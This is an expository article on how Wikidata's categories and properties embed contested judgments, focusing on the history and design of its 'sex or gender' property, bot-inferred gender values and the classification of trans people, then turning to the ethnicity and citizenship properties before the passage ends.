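# How categories and schemas in knowledge bases encode contested judgments about gender, ethnicity, nationality and statehood

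## What a schema is and where judgments enter it

A knowledge base stores facts in a structured form that programs can query. Where an encyclopedia article has the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", a knowledge base has three linked parts, "France, capital, Paris", which a program can look up, count or combine with other facts. A knowledge base that links things to each other in this way is a knowledge graph. Before anyone can enter a fact, someone has to decide what form facts take. The ontology is the set of categories and relations that a knowledge base uses, with the rules that connect them. The schema is the set of rules on what editors may record about each kind of thing, and in what form.

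Wikidata is the largest knowledge graph that anyone can edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also hosts Wikipedia, launched it in October 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Volunteers write the entries with much help from automated imports. Wikipedia uses the data. Google's Knowledge Graph and Amazon's Alexa also use it, according to *Wikidata's Worldview* (Iliadis and Gonzalez, 2025).

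### One person's item

The entry for one person, place or concept in Wikidata is an item. A small part of the item for the scientist Marie Curie, in simplified form, looks like this:

| Property | Value | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| instance of | human | |
| occupation | physicist | |
| occupation | chemist | |
| spouse | Pierre Curie | start 1895, end 1906 |
| award received | Nobel Prize in Physics | year 1903 |

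Each row is a statement, which records one fact using an item, a property (a named field or relation, such as "spouse") and a value. Wikidata numbers its items and properties, so "spouse" is P26 in every language. Qualifiers add details to a statement. For example, a qualifier lets a program tell that the Curies' marriage ended in 1906. Editors can also attach references, which record a statement's provenance, or where it came from.

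A statement's rank determines whether a query returns it by default. A city's item may list twenty population figures, one for each census. If editors mark the latest as preferred, a simple query returns only that figure. If they mark none as preferred, it returns every figure of normal rank. Editors use the third rank, deprecated, for values they know to be wrong but want to keep on record, perhaps because an old reference work still prints them. Simple queries omit these values.

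The first row of the table puts Curie in a class, a category to which items belong. "Instance of" ties an individual to a class, while "subclass of" ties a narrower class to a wider one. For example, every violin is a string instrument, so "violin" is a subclass of "string instrument". Editors often mix the two up. Dadalto and colleagues found in 2022 that a vast number of entries served as both classes and instances (cited in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, 2025). In July 2025, Wikidata had about 4.24 million classes, and all but 28,648 of them led upwards to a single root class called "entity" (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design*, 2025).

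Curie is an instance of "human" and of no narrower class. Wikidata has classes such as "man" and "plumber" below "human", but by convention people are direct instances of "human", and properties record other details such as gender, occupation and title. A program that asks for instances of "plumber" will therefore miss the plumbers, because their trade is recorded under "occupation". As Doğan and Patel-Schneider point out, Wikidata has no way to infer one from the other, so users have to know the convention.

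Property constraints are rules on which values or items a property should have. "Spouse", for example, has a symmetry constraint, which means that if x has spouse y, y should have spouse x. *Wikidata Constraints on MARS* (Martin and Patel-Schneider, 2020) reported that in June 2020 a checking tool listed more than 3,800 marriages that Wikidata recorded for only one spouse. Breaking a constraint triggers a warning but does not block the edit. Editors then decide whether to repair the data or accept an exception.

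### How one link changes many answers

Most useful questions are about a class and everything below it. Take four invented facts:

```
Moth Hall     instance of    tea house
tea house     subclass of    café
café          subclass of    restaurant
restaurant    subclass of    business
```

A program that needs a list of all restaurants starts at "restaurant", gathers every class that leads up to it through any number of "subclass of" links, and returns the instances of all of them, including Moth Hall. If an editor decides that a café is a kind of shop instead and moves that one class under "shop", Moth Hall drops off the list along with every other café and tea house in the database, even though nobody has edited their items.

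Single links in real hierarchies can have effects this large. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, searched for classes that fell under two others that Wikidata declares disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. A declaration that names n classes creates n(n−1)/2 disjoint pairs, and nothing below one member of a pair may also fall below the other. In August 2024, 51 pairs had classes that fell under both members. Summed over the pairs, there were 86,042 violations by classes and almost ten million by individual items.

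The researchers then looked for the highest class at which each contradiction appeared, and found 14,480 such classes. More than 10,000 of them traced back to a single class, "gene". Editors had used it both for a sequence of bases, which is information and so abstract, and for the molecule inside a cell, which is concrete. Logic can be used to detect the contradiction, but not to decide which link to remove. Doğan and Patel-Schneider say the two meanings ought to have separate items, but propose the simpler repair of treating genes as physical and removing the link that makes them abstract.

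*WiCleanData* (2026) observes that Wikidata's hierarchy has no clear specification, so there are no set rules for settling such a question. The paper's cleaning method leaves much of the decision to a language model. For each recorded link from class *a* up to class *b*, the model receives the two labels and descriptions and judges whether *a* is a subclass of *b* and whether *b* is a subclass of *a*. The method confirms the link if only the first answer is yes, reverses it if only the second is yes, treats the classes as equivalent if both are yes, and marks the link as irrelevant if both are no. It also drops classes three or more levels deep that have no Wikipedia page. These steps probably make the hierarchy tidier, but they also bring in standards from outside Wikidata, namely the word meanings that a model learned in training and Wikipedia editors' views on what deserves an article.

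### Six choices a designer cannot avoid

The position of a class is one of six points at which somebody has to choose.

- Which classes exist? Wikidata has an item labelled "ice cream" in English and "gelato" in Italian. It has another for gelato as a distinct dessert, whose Italian description gives percentages for milk fat and air. Provo (2022), in *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams*, uses the pair to show how far a concept can depend on a culture.
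- Which values may a field hold? A rule that a place of birth must be a location leaves an editor without a good answer for a child born on a ship.
- How many values may one item have? Wikidata expects a territory to have one capital. South Africa has three.
- Where does a class sit in the hierarchy? A botanist puts the tomato under "fruit" and a cook puts it under "vegetable".
- What does a missing value mean? If a flight is missing from an airline's timetable, there is no flight. If a spouse is missing from Wikidata, the person may never have married, or nobody may have entered the marriage. Editors can remove the doubt by entering "no value", as they have done for the root class "entity", which has no class above it.
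- Is the claim attributed to anyone? A museum can record Rembrandt as the painter of a portrait, or record that a named scholar credited Rembrandt with it in a certain year. Wikidata's item for the Earth combines the two approaches. It gives an origin 4,540 million years ago as a plain statement, with a qualifier noting that Young Earth creationism disputes it.

### Errors, gaps and schemas that take a side

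Critics of knowledge bases often confuse three different complaints. The first is about factual errors. For example, an astronomy database might give 1939 as the year Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto, when the correct year is 1930. Everyone accepts the evidence, and one edit corrects the mistake.

Suppose instead that every statement in the database is correct, but it has thousands of entries on European astronomers and a few dozen on Indian ones. A program that counts or ranks astronomers will give a skewed result. Adding entries fixes the uneven coverage without changing the rules.

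A schema can encode a contested judgment even when the dates are right and the coverage is even. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, because Pluto has not cleared other bodies from the region of its orbit. Some planetary scientists reject that definition and would count any body, short of a star, that is massive enough for gravity to make it round. A database that follows the Union lists eight planets in the solar system. That list is correct under the database's own rules, and adding entries would not make Pluto a planet. To satisfy the scientists who object, the editors would have to change the class or find a way to record both definitions.

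A practical way to tell the three apart is to ask what change would resolve the complaint. Iliadis and Gonzalez mapped Wikidata's upper classes as a network and report, among their preliminary findings on bias, that "notable work" is mostly associated with Western literature. If the property accepts a Tamil novel as readily as an English one, that is a gap in coverage, and editors can close it by adding Tamil novels. They also found duplicate items for "justice" and a class "bad" that includes both environmental dangers and fictional characters. These look like poor maintenance. They may well reflect the habits of the people who edit Wikidata, as the paper argues, but they do not show that its schema favours one party to a dispute.

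The categories overlap in some cases. Some of the 3,800 one-sided marriages were presumably gaps and others legitimate exceptions, but the report could not distinguish them. Rules can also cause gaps. Provo notes that Wikipedia's policies prefer published secondary sources, and that some editors consider oral traditions unsuitable because they class them as primary sources. A community that keeps its history orally will then have thin coverage no matter how many volunteers it sends. Provo distinguishes this problem, which concerns what the structure can represent, from the more familiar complaint about missing articles on women or the Global South.

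### Two views of category design

How people judge a schema depends on what they think categories are. Formal ontologists hold that good categories describe reality and that logic can expose bad ones. Basic Formal Ontology, a widely used set of top-level categories, allows a class only if it corresponds to something that recurs across many things and reflects a real pattern in the world. By this test, "pencil" is a class but "former fan of ABBA" is not, although Wikidata would accept it as one.

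The best-known test in this tradition is OntoClean, which Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty introduced in 2000. Modellers label each class with a few very general features, then check whether the "subclass of" links are consistent with them. The first feature is rigidity. A class is rigid if none of its members could stop belonging to it, as with "person", and anti-rigid if every member could, as with "student". An anti-rigid class can never sit above a rigid one. If "person" were a subclass of "student", every person would have to be a student for as long as they existed, which contradicts the fact that any student can stop being one. *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean* (2002) applies the same reasoning to a mistake that modellers actually make, which is to put "engine" under "car part". If someone moves an engine from a car to a boat, it is still an engine but no longer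 a car part.

Another feature is identity, the conditions under which two things count as the same. One modelling team's proposal to put "time interval" under "time duration" was mistaken because 1:00–2:00 on Tuesday and 2:00–3:00 on Wednesday are two intervals with the same duration, an hour. An interval therefore has a duration but cannot be a kind of duration. The third feature, unity, concerns whether the members of a class are wholes. "Ocean" does not belong under "water", although oceans consist of water, because the Atlantic is a whole and an amount of water is not.

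The method catches real mistakes and doesn't depend on anyone's politics, but it cannot supply the labels. Guarino and Welty explain in *An Overview of OntoClean* that its purpose is to help people "explore the logical consequences of making certain choices", and they call their own assignments intuitive and not definitive. An ontology of a religion in which persons become spirits at death could label "person" anti-rigid and still pass. Similarly, the method could find a contradiction in a definition of "woman" or "country", but it could not choose between two consistent definitions. This is a major limitation, and it is easy to forget in practice. The same chapter quotes the medical modeller Alan Rector, who was grateful to spend less time arguing with doctors "that the way I want to model the world is right". Proving that a model is consistent helps to support that claim but is not enough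 to establish it.

The other tradition treats classification as a social act that benefits some people and disadvantages others. Its standard work, *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), studies disease codes, nursing records and apartheid race categories. Bowker and Star write, "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." The book argues that once a category becomes part of infrastructure such as forms, software and budgets, people stop noticing that anyone chose it, even though it still advantages some people over others.

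One of their examples concerns how many values a field may hold. In October 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its official statistics. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington for the option, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups had fought it because they expected the figures to lose distinctions that mattered for policy. Both sides had something real to lose, and testing the options for logical soundness would not have helped to decide between them.

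Hope Olson, a scholar of library classification, made a related argument about catalogues in *The Power to Name* (2001) and *How We Construct Subjects* (2008). The second criticises the strict hierarchy that library classification inherited from Aristotle and proposes a model of connected knowledge instead. Provo initially hoped that knowledge graphs, being networks, might be what Olson had in mind, but came to a more cautious conclusion. Knowledge graphs descend partly from older artificial intelligence projects such as Cyc, an attempt begun in 1984 to write down common sense as formal statements. The critic Alison Adam had objected that Cyc labelled some material as "beliefs" but presented its builders' own outlook as fact. On this account, a schema can favour a view by leaving it unattributed.

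Canning, Brown and colleagues (2022) build LINCS, a Canadian service that converts humanities research data into linked form. In *The Power to Structure*, they start from the premise that no decision in such a system is purely technical. They observe that most criticism has dealt with the terms in controlled vocabularies, the official lists from which cataloguers must choose, and has paid less attention to the fields that those terms fill. Their example is the Canadian columnist Violet McNaughton. A direct link would accurately record that McNaughton wrote the column "Jottings Way", but it would have no place for details about the labour involved. The ontology that LINCS adopted records the writing of the column as an event between person and work, and those details can be attached to the event.

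Writers on this side also make concessions. Bowker and Star add that the silencing is "not inherently a bad thing" and that nobody can escape it. They ask for classifications that people can revise and that keep traces of how they came about. Provo credits Wikidata with open discussion pages, a public edit history and room for conflicting claims, but accepts that its loose, bottom-up modelling makes it inconsistent and much less usable. Canning and colleagues are suspicious of universal schemas, but they chose a shared core ontology, the museum standard CIDOC CRM, because datasets built on unrelated structures could not be searched together. They value it partly because it can record who asserted a statement. They also report that it takes extra time and expertise to use, and that other researchers have found it a poor fit for Indigenous ways of knowing.

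The formal and social views of schemas conflict less than their vocabularies suggest. Formal tests rule out incoherent schemas but usually leave more than one coherent option. Social critics can add little on whether an engine is part of a car, but they have a good deal to say about the consequences of choosing one coherent schema over another.

Wikidata avoids one such choice by not ranking its top-level divisions. Basic Formal Ontology first splits everything into things that persist, such as a table, and things that happen, such as a wedding. Wikidata instead places several divisions side by side under "entity": abstract or concrete, individual or collective, observable or unobservable. "Human", for example, is both concrete and individual. Only classes in the same division exclude each other, so editors can add a division without disturbing the rest. Doğan and Patel-Schneider call this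 framework pluralism and distinguish it from treating all opinions as equally justified.

Practice falls short of the design. Of the classes examined, about 2.7 million were placed on only one axis, 1.35 million on two, and 61 on all five axes tested. Editors had deprecated three of the seven axes under "entity", and none of the seven had a cited source. Lower in the hierarchy, "animal" has an axis that separates humans from all other animals. Dividing animals into whales and non-whales would be equally valid logically, but the human axis is preferred for its use in law, ethics and ordinary speech.

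Using several axes of classification helps when people sort the same things by different features, as the botanist and the cook do with the tomato. It helps much less when people disagree about who or what belongs in a particular class. A schema can record Pluto as a dwarf planet, a round body and a member of the Kuiper belt, but a query for planets will still return one list that either includes Pluto or doesn't.

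## "Sex or gender" in Wikidata

Wikidata records a person's sex or gender with a single property, P21, which has the English label "sex or gender". Baker and Mahal (2024), in *I have always found the whole area a minefield*, counted more than 8.32 million statements that use it. About 6.25 million have the value "male" and 2 million "female". Fewer than 5,000 describe people as trans, non-binary, intersex or another gender.

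Sex usually means the physical characteristics that lead a doctor or midwife to register a baby as male or female. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. The two match for most people, who are called cisgender. A transgender (or trans) person's gender identity differs from the sex they were registered as at birth. For example, a trans woman was registered male at birth and identifies as a woman. Non-binary people do not identify as exclusively a man or a woman. Intersex people have bodies that do not fit the usual definitions of male and female.

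People disagree about whether sex or gender makes someone a woman. On one view, "woman" and "female" refer to a person's sex, and identity does not change it. On the other, they refer to gender, and trans women are women. A query for women has to follow one view or the other when it includes trans women or leaves them out.

### One field for two concepts

Wikidata had items for "male" and "female" by 13 November 2012, less than three weeks after its launch. On the same day a user created an item for "genderqueer", which editors later renamed "non-binary". An editor proposed the property P21 on 2 February 2013, and after a short discussion it went live two days later under the name "gender". *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata* (Metilli and Paolini, 2023) lists four values that it allowed: male, female, intersex and unknown. Baker and Mahal instead report two values on the first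 day, with "intersex" added on the next.

On the property's first day, its English label changed from "gender" to "sex" and back, while the Italian, Portuguese and Czech labels used words for sex, according to the Betty and Gordon Moore Library's *Wikidata and Gender* (2017). Because all these labels belonged to the same property, an Italian editor who entered someone's sex and an English editor who entered someone's gender produced identical statements, and nobody could later tell which one an editor had meant.

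Some editors saw no difficulty, and one wrote, "A sex property needs only male/female options." Another editor, Kaldari, asked what to enter when a person's sex and gender differed, and proposed changing the label back to "gender". Others preferred "sex", and editors also discussed having two properties. On 26 December 2013 an editor changed the English label to "sex (or gender)", which became "sex or gender" a month later. In July 2014 the editor Emw wrote that there was "little appetite" for separating sex and gender.

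The merger was a deliberate compromise. Most sources on most people do not distinguish sex from gender, so a merged field let editors enter what they found without interpreting it. But it disadvantaged the small number of people whose sex and gender differ. Baker and Mahal add that the reasoning stayed on the discussion pages, so later users of the data saw only a field that seemed to assert that there are two genders.

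In July 2017, the list of values for "sex or gender" had six entries: male, female, genderqueer, intersex, transgender male and transgender female. By December 2021, the property's discussion page allowed 40 values, and editors were using 31 different values. The list included "agender", "two-spirit", "eunuch" and "cogenitor", a sex that exists only in fiction, but not "man". One value in use, "hermaphrodite", was not on the list. Many people find the term offensive when applied to humans; an editor had applied it to a snail. The value stayed because property constraints only raise warnings.

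### How bots filled the field

Two days after P21 went live, a user asked for permission to run a bot that would automatically copy gender from Wikipedia's categories. The user reasoned that it was safe to mark everyone in the category "Women physicists" as female. Editors approved the request on 17 February. At least seven bots added gender statements in the project's first two years, and coverage had reached 93.8% by June 2015.

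Metilli and Paolini list four main sources. People had at least handled the data in Wikipedia categories, such as "Women physicists" in English or "Mann" (man) in German, and in library files such as VIAF and the German GND, which libraries use to tell authors apart. But copying from these sources also meant copying their categories and mistakes. A Wikipedia category carries no citation, and a library record may rest on what a cataloguer assumed from the name on a title page. Once a bot has copied such an assumption into Wikidata, the assumption appears in two places, which can look like confirmation.

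First names are less reliable. Someone called Alice is usually a woman, but Andrea is normally a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and many names are common for both. The last method, which bots used on a smaller scale, was to count the pronouns in a person's Wikipedia article and go by the most frequent. This can fail when a short article about a woman is mostly about her husband. Even an accurate count only shows which pronoun Wikipedia's editors chose. Some non-binary people use "he" or "she", and an article may not have been updated since a trans person transitioned.

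Automatic additions did not stop in 2015. In February 2021 a cataloguer, Crystal Clements (now Yragui), was adding biographies and left P21 empty wherever research could not establish the person's sex or gender. Two bots filled the gaps. For someone called James M. Smith, they worked like this:

```
label of the person's item     James M. Smith
first bot adds                 given name: James
item for the name "James"      instance of: male given name
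second bot adds                sex or gender: male
```

Together, the two bots turned a fact about a name into a claim about a person, though each step looks harmless on its own. The first bot split up a name, and "James" is a male given name. Clements had left the field empty on purpose, and entering "unknown" would have recorded that decision.

Metilli and Paolini think it likely that a significant number of the resulting values are still wrong, but give no estimate. Field, Park and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, inferred gender from the pronouns in Wikipedia biographies and found that it matched Wikidata in 98.0% of cases. That is accurate enough for most aggregate comparisons between men and women. It is a weaker check on the bots, because some of them had also counted pronouns.

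*Do you care about my gender?* (Metilli, Melis and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors and bots added gender for more than nine million people over ten years. If the 2% mismatch rate held for all of them, there would be about 180,000 mismatches, many times the number of people with any value other than male or female. A method with a low overall error rate can also be wrong about a large share of a small group. Field and colleagues came across biographies that Wikipedia placed in non-binary categories while Wikidata had a binary value.

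### Trans women and the search for women

Disputes over trans people peaked in August 2013, when the American whistleblower Chelsea Manning came out as a trans woman. Editors repeatedly reversed one another's changes to her name and gender, and some left hostile comments. Until then, editors had entered some trans women as "transgender female" and others as "female". After several such disputes, they used the trans values more consistently.

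That made the position of those values in the class hierarchy matter much more. In 2014 someone changed it, and it stayed that way for two years:

```
Before the change    transgender female   subclass of   female
                     transgender male     subclass of   male

2014 to 2016         (neither link exists)

Since 2016           transgender female   subclass of   female
                     transgender male     subclass of   male
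```

Consider a query for every human whose "sex or gender" is "female" or any class below "female". Here is what it would return for three invented people:

| Person | Value of "sex or gender" | Before the change | 2014 to 2016 | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cisgender woman | female | returned | returned | returned |
| B, a trans woman | transgender female | returned | missing | returned |
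| C, a trans woman | female | returned | returned | returned |

B drops off the list of women and returns two years later, although nobody has edited B's item. Metilli and Paolini conclude that the change made trans men and women effectively invisible, which is true of people in B's position but not of those in C's. A simpler query, for the exact value "female" without its subclasses, would miss B in all three periods, so the 2016 repair helped only people who knew to include the subclasses.

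Few people were affected. In early 2015, in the middle of the episode, *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (Klein and Konieczny 2015) found 89 people with the value "transgender female" and 20 with "transgender male" in a dataset of roughly two and a half million. Their absence would not have shifted any overall statistic about women, but a single missing name would have been easy to notice in a particular list, such as one of women composers.

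Metilli and Paolini call the restored links the correct classification. That is true if "female" is a gender, but if it is a sex, "transgender female" does not belong under it and restoring the link was the mistake. The rest of the hierarchy did not settle which it was, because until about 2020 "female" was itself a subclass of "female organism", the value for animals. If both links existed at the same time, as Metilli and Paolini's account suggests, Wikidata implied that every trans woman was a female organism. People who define women by sex would reject the link from "transgender female" to "female", and people who define them by gender would reject the link from "female" to "female organism".

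In 2020 editors apparently tried to fix this by placing "male" and "female" under a new class called "gendered". "Non-binary", "third gender" and "transgender person" stayed under "gender", so a program that gathered everything below "gender" in December 2021 would have missed both "male" and "female". Metilli and Paolini know of no model of gender in the literature that divides genders this way.

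Having separate values for "female" and "transgender female" also leaves everyone who uses the data to decide how to count trans women. Metilli and Paolini count them as women. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) collected the names of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata to test language models. It found 12 gender values, and because most were rare, it combined everyone not identified as male or female into a "non-binary" group of 66 or 67 names. Read literally, that rule classifies a politician with the value "transgender female" as non-binary. Few trans women would describe themselves that way, and neither would people who consider them male. Grouping rare values is a normal way to handle small samples, but it seemed reasonable here only because the schema gave trans women a value separate from both "male" and "female".

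### Brothers, mothers and other relatives

Wikidata's family properties also encoded gender. At first there were separate properties for brother and sister, uncle and aunt, and stepfather and stepmother, which left no way to record a non-binary relative. Editors replaced "uncle" and "aunt" with "relative" in 2013, and a qualifier on each statement gives the exact relationship.

Wikidata did not replace its "brother" and "sister" properties with "sibling" until 2017. Opponents objected that several languages have no everyday word for "sibling". In Italian, for instance, the label has to be "fratello o sorella" ("brother or sister"). "Stepparent" replaced the two step-parent properties the same year.

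Wikidata kept separate properties for "mother" and "father" after editors proposed merging them into "parent" in 2013, 2015 and 2016 but failed each time to reach the broad agreement that such a change requires. Both properties remained in March 2022, and Baker and Mahal still listed them among Wikidata's family properties in 2024. A newer property, "parent (unspecified)", covers other cases, but editors did not intend it as a replacement. They can use it to record a non-binary parent, but its label suggests that the parent is either the mother or the father and that nobody has yet established which.

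Now that gender has been taken out of the family properties, a program has to look up a sibling's P21 value to choose between "brother" and "sister". The change therefore made the accuracy of P21 more important.

### What the counts can show

In April 2022 Metilli and Paolini counted about 5.7 million men and 1.8 million women in Wikidata, with trans men and women included. They compared the smaller groups with estimates for the general population:

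| Group | People in Wikidata | Rate in Wikidata | Estimate for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans women | 1,089 | 61 per 100,000 women | at least 355 per 100,000 for all trans people |
| Trans men | 282 | 5 per 100,000 men | (included above) |
| Non-binary people | 585 | 8 per 100,000 | about 360 per 100,000 |
| Intersex people | 132 | 2 per 100,000 | at least 18 per 100,000 |

The gaps are wide, but the estimate for non-binary people comes from a study of living adults in the United States, while Wikidata covers people from every century, most of whom left no record of how they saw themselves. Of the 585 non-binary people in Wikidata, 484 were born in the 20th century. The few earlier ones include Xu Deng, a Chinese doctor who lived around the year 200, and the Public Universal Friend, an 18th-century figure. The United States had 156 and the European Union 56. This difference probably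 reflects who comes out publicly and who edits Wikidata more than how many non-binary people live in each place.

The count of trans people includes only those whose items have a trans value, so it omits a trans woman whose item has "female". Some trans women would prefer to be recorded that way. A low count can therefore mean that editors have overlooked trans people, or that they have respected some people's wish not to be labelled as trans.

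Metilli and Paolini also collected about 600 English-language discussions of gender among Wikidata's editors, from October 2012 to September 2021, and used software to group words that tend to occur together. "Transgender" and "intersex" were prominent in the main group on gender identity, while "non-binary" ranked only 24th. They take this as a sign that editors have marginalised non-binary people. This evidence is fairly weak, since discussion of 585 people among millions is likely to be rare anyway. Non-binary editors also don't seem especially scarce. In a 2021 survey of the community, 2.9% of respondents were non-binary, 16% women and 75% men.

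The basic design had not changed by August 2026. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found a P21 value for 80.28% of the 6.5 million people in its dataset, where trans men and women were still recorded separately from "male" and "female". The dataset included fewer people than Wikidata did in 2022, so the figure does not mean that coverage has fallen since 2015.

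### What the field should record

Editors who want P21 to record sex regard it as a fact about the body that is easier to establish than an inner identity and that law and custom have long relied on. One argued in 2013 that nobody could be King of France, or vote in the 19th century, without being a biological male, and added, "Your gender has nothing to do with it". Medical researchers have their own reasons to record sex, and in the patient-record format maintained by the research network OHDSI, the "gender" field actually means sex assigned at birth. A proposal on OHDSI's forum, *Can we migrate from "gender" to "sex" please?*, would add a field for sex, with a third value for intersex patients, and record gender separately as an observation.

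Unlike a clinic, Wikidata's editors can't examine people and must depend on published sources. Kaldari replied in 2013 that these sources seldom establish a person's sex in the cases where it matters. They usually make clear which gender a well-known trans person identifies with, but not always whether the person has had surgery, and they hardly ever reveal that someone is intersex. On the French example, Baker and Mahal argue that such exclusions had everything to do with gender, especially with who had the power to assign it. Both readings lead to the same value for almost everyone in the historical record, so the example doesn't show which is right.

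Kaldari wanted the field to record the gender by which a person is publicly known. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* (Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys, 2022) describes a way to do this for academics. The editor quotes a sentence containing the person's pronouns from a university profile page, links to an archived copy, gives the date, and notes that the value was inferred from grammar. Anyone can then check the statement. Pronouns don't always indicate a person's gender, but the method relies on the person's own choice of words rather than a bot's guess.

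This works much less well for the dead. Baker and Mahal help run Beyond Notability, a database of women who worked in British archaeology, history and heritage between 1870 and 1950. One of these women appears in the archives only as Mrs Edward Power. Her first name is lost, and the only evidence of her gender is her married title. The project therefore calls its field "assigned gender", which makes clear that the value is the gender other people took someone to be.

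In 2019 an editor proposed splitting P21 by renaming it "gender" and creating a new property for sex. Supporters argued that sex and gender are different concepts and need separate fields. Opponents feared that people would harass trans and non-binary people by filling in the sex field, and pointed out that some languages do not distinguish the two words. The proposal did not reach consensus. The harassment argument is hard to dismiss, because a separate sex field would add new information about very few people, most of them trans or intersex. But with a single field, people who care about sex as a category cannot tell which values refer to it.

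*Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* draws on Weathington and Brubaker's 2023 study of arguments among editors to report that editors have debated whether to split P21, and what information should take priority in it, ever since they created it. It also reports, from the same study, that editors have treated sexual orientation quite differently. Some opposed having a property for it at all. Unlike P21, the property that exists is limited to people who have stated their orientation "themselves, unambiguously", or on whose orientation historians widely agree after their death.

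In 2023, Yragui suggested that Wikidata stop making statements about sex and gender altogether, but accepted that this was unlikely and proposed, as a compromise, that the community put accuracy before completeness. Rodriguez argues in *The P21 Problem* that the "sex or gender" property (P21) may violate the consent and privacy of living people, and offers guidelines to reduce misgendering. Wikidata marks some properties as likely to infringe privacy, but P21 was not among them in June 2022, according to American Libraries' *Too Much Information?* (2022). *Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms* reports similar concerns from a pilot in which more than seventy libraries, museums and other institutions added people to Wikidata.

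Some properties have constraints that warn editors when a person's item lacks a P21 value, which discourages them from leaving it blank. At a February 2023 meeting of editors and librarians, one participant proposed removing all of these constraints, arguing that the value is never essential. The notes, *Pronouns+ in Wikidata* (2023), also record an experienced editor's objection that each new discussion forces LGBT+ editors either to spend effort defending themselves or to let others decide for them.

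The meeting's main subject was whether to record pronouns more carefully. The organisers had considered only English, and a participant from the National Library of Israel pointed out that in Hebrew and Arabic the word for "you" also matters a great deal. Notes from a 2023 conference, on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Improve understanding and description of Wikidata gender labels*, mention that editors had used P21 to fill in the pronoun property. Bots had also used pronouns to fill in P21, so an error in one field could end up in the other.

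Many people still want the field because it makes inequality visible. Klein, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*, used Wikidata to measure how few of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, which had been difficult before. The share in English Wikipedia rose from 15.5% in 2014 to 19.2% in 2022, and Odell and colleagues credit much of the rise to volunteer projects. They also point out that an empty field erases people who spent their lives fighting for recognition of their gender. WikiProject LGBT, a group of editors, recommends adding gender and sexual orientation to items about LGBT people as the best way to help. The people who work on the Wikimedia Foundation's statistics on coverage gaps know about the problems with P21, but concluded in 2023 that it was their best option and that they should switch if a better schema appeared.

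A well-sourced sample would be enough to estimate the share of women and measure the gender gap, without a value for every living person. It would probably be more trustworthy than millions of guesses from first names. Other uses do need individual entries, such as listing women engineers who still lack an article, but they involve people with public careers, many of whom have described themselves somewhere that an editor can cite.

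### Other designs

Much of the trouble with "transgender female" comes from combining two facts, gender and gender modality, in one value. Gender modality is how a person's gender identity relates to the sex assigned to them at birth, so "cisgender" and "transgender" are modalities. A schema could have one field for gender, with the value "woman", and another for modality, with the value "transgender". A search for women would then use only the gender field, and nobody could remove trans women from the results by changing a class link.

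The modality field would probably have few entries for cisgender people, just as few heterosexual people have a statement for sexual orientation, because they rarely announce it. An empty field could therefore mean that the person is cisgender or that nobody knows. Filling it in for a trans person who has not come out publicly could do serious harm.

The design is also not neutral, because it classes trans women as women, which people who define women by sex would not accept. Adding a third field, for sex, would let each user of the data apply their own definition. But it would also publish the birth sex of living trans people, which is what opponents of the 2019 split feared. It is difficult to see how a schema could be fully fair to both definitions and also fully protect trans people's privacy.

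If the values stay combined, the class hierarchy can at least reflect both facts. Homosaurus, a controlled vocabulary of LGBTQ terms, places "Trans women" under both "Women" and "Transgender people", so a search from either one will find it. Wikidata also allows a class to have two parents, but in December 2021 "transgender female" appeared only under "female". The class "transgender person" had two subclasses, "transfeminine" and "transmasculine", which editors seldom used as values.

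Adding more values and links does not solve every case. In a 2019 keynote to Wikidata's editors, the researcher Os Keyes discussed the hijra, a long-established group in South Asia that Wikidata classed under "non-binary". Keyes explained that hijra include trans women, intersex people and many gay people, but not non-binary people assigned female at birth, and that almost no hijra would call themselves non-binary. The link was still there two years after the keynote. Keyes had doubted that hijra could change it themselves. Wikidata had about 20,000 active editors at the time, and if the world's roughly one million hijra took part at the same rate as everyone else, fewer than three of those editors would be hijra.

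Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their contents for search engines, takes a different approach from Wikidata. Its gender property lists two values, Male and Female, and accepts any text for people who are neither. The definition includes the note "we do not try to enumerate all possibilities". Dan Brickley, who works on the vocabulary, explained the reason when someone asked how to describe a mixed sports team. Brickley wrote that fixed lists of genders "have many problems" and that free text leaves more room for expression. In July 2026, between 10,000 and 100,000 web domains used the property.

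Free text spares Schema.org from deciding whether hijra are non-binary, and nothing in the design gives trans women a separate value. In exchange, it gives men and women a standard value and leaves everyone else with a string of characters. One website may write "non-binary" and another "nonbinary", and a program will count two genders unless someone has written a rule to match them.

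## Ethnic group and country of citizenship in Wikidata

Editors and bots have filled in "sex or gender" for most of the people in Wikidata, often on little evidence, but they have filled in ethnicity for only about one in eighty. The description of the ethnicity property, P172 or "ethnic group", discourages editors from using it freely. A separate property, P27 or "country of citizenship", records a legal tie between a person and a state. Ethnicity and citizenship often differ, as with a Kurdish novelist who may be a citizen of Turkey, Iraq or Sweden. The two fields are easy to confuse because "nationality" covers both in everyday English.

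### A very high standard of proof

According to the description of Wikidata's *ethnic group (P172)* property, there is a consensus that "a VERY high standard of proof is needed". Accepted evidence is that the person claims the ethnicity, that scholars widely agree on it, or, if the person is fictional, that the work portrays them that way.

Each criterion rests on a different idea of what ethnicity is. Accepting a person's own claim treats ethnicity as an identity that the person knows best. This works well for living people who have spoken about their background, but it doesn't take the group's opinion into account. The Cherokee Nation decides who its citizens are, yet under this wording someone could claim to be Cherokee and qualify without the Nation's agreement.

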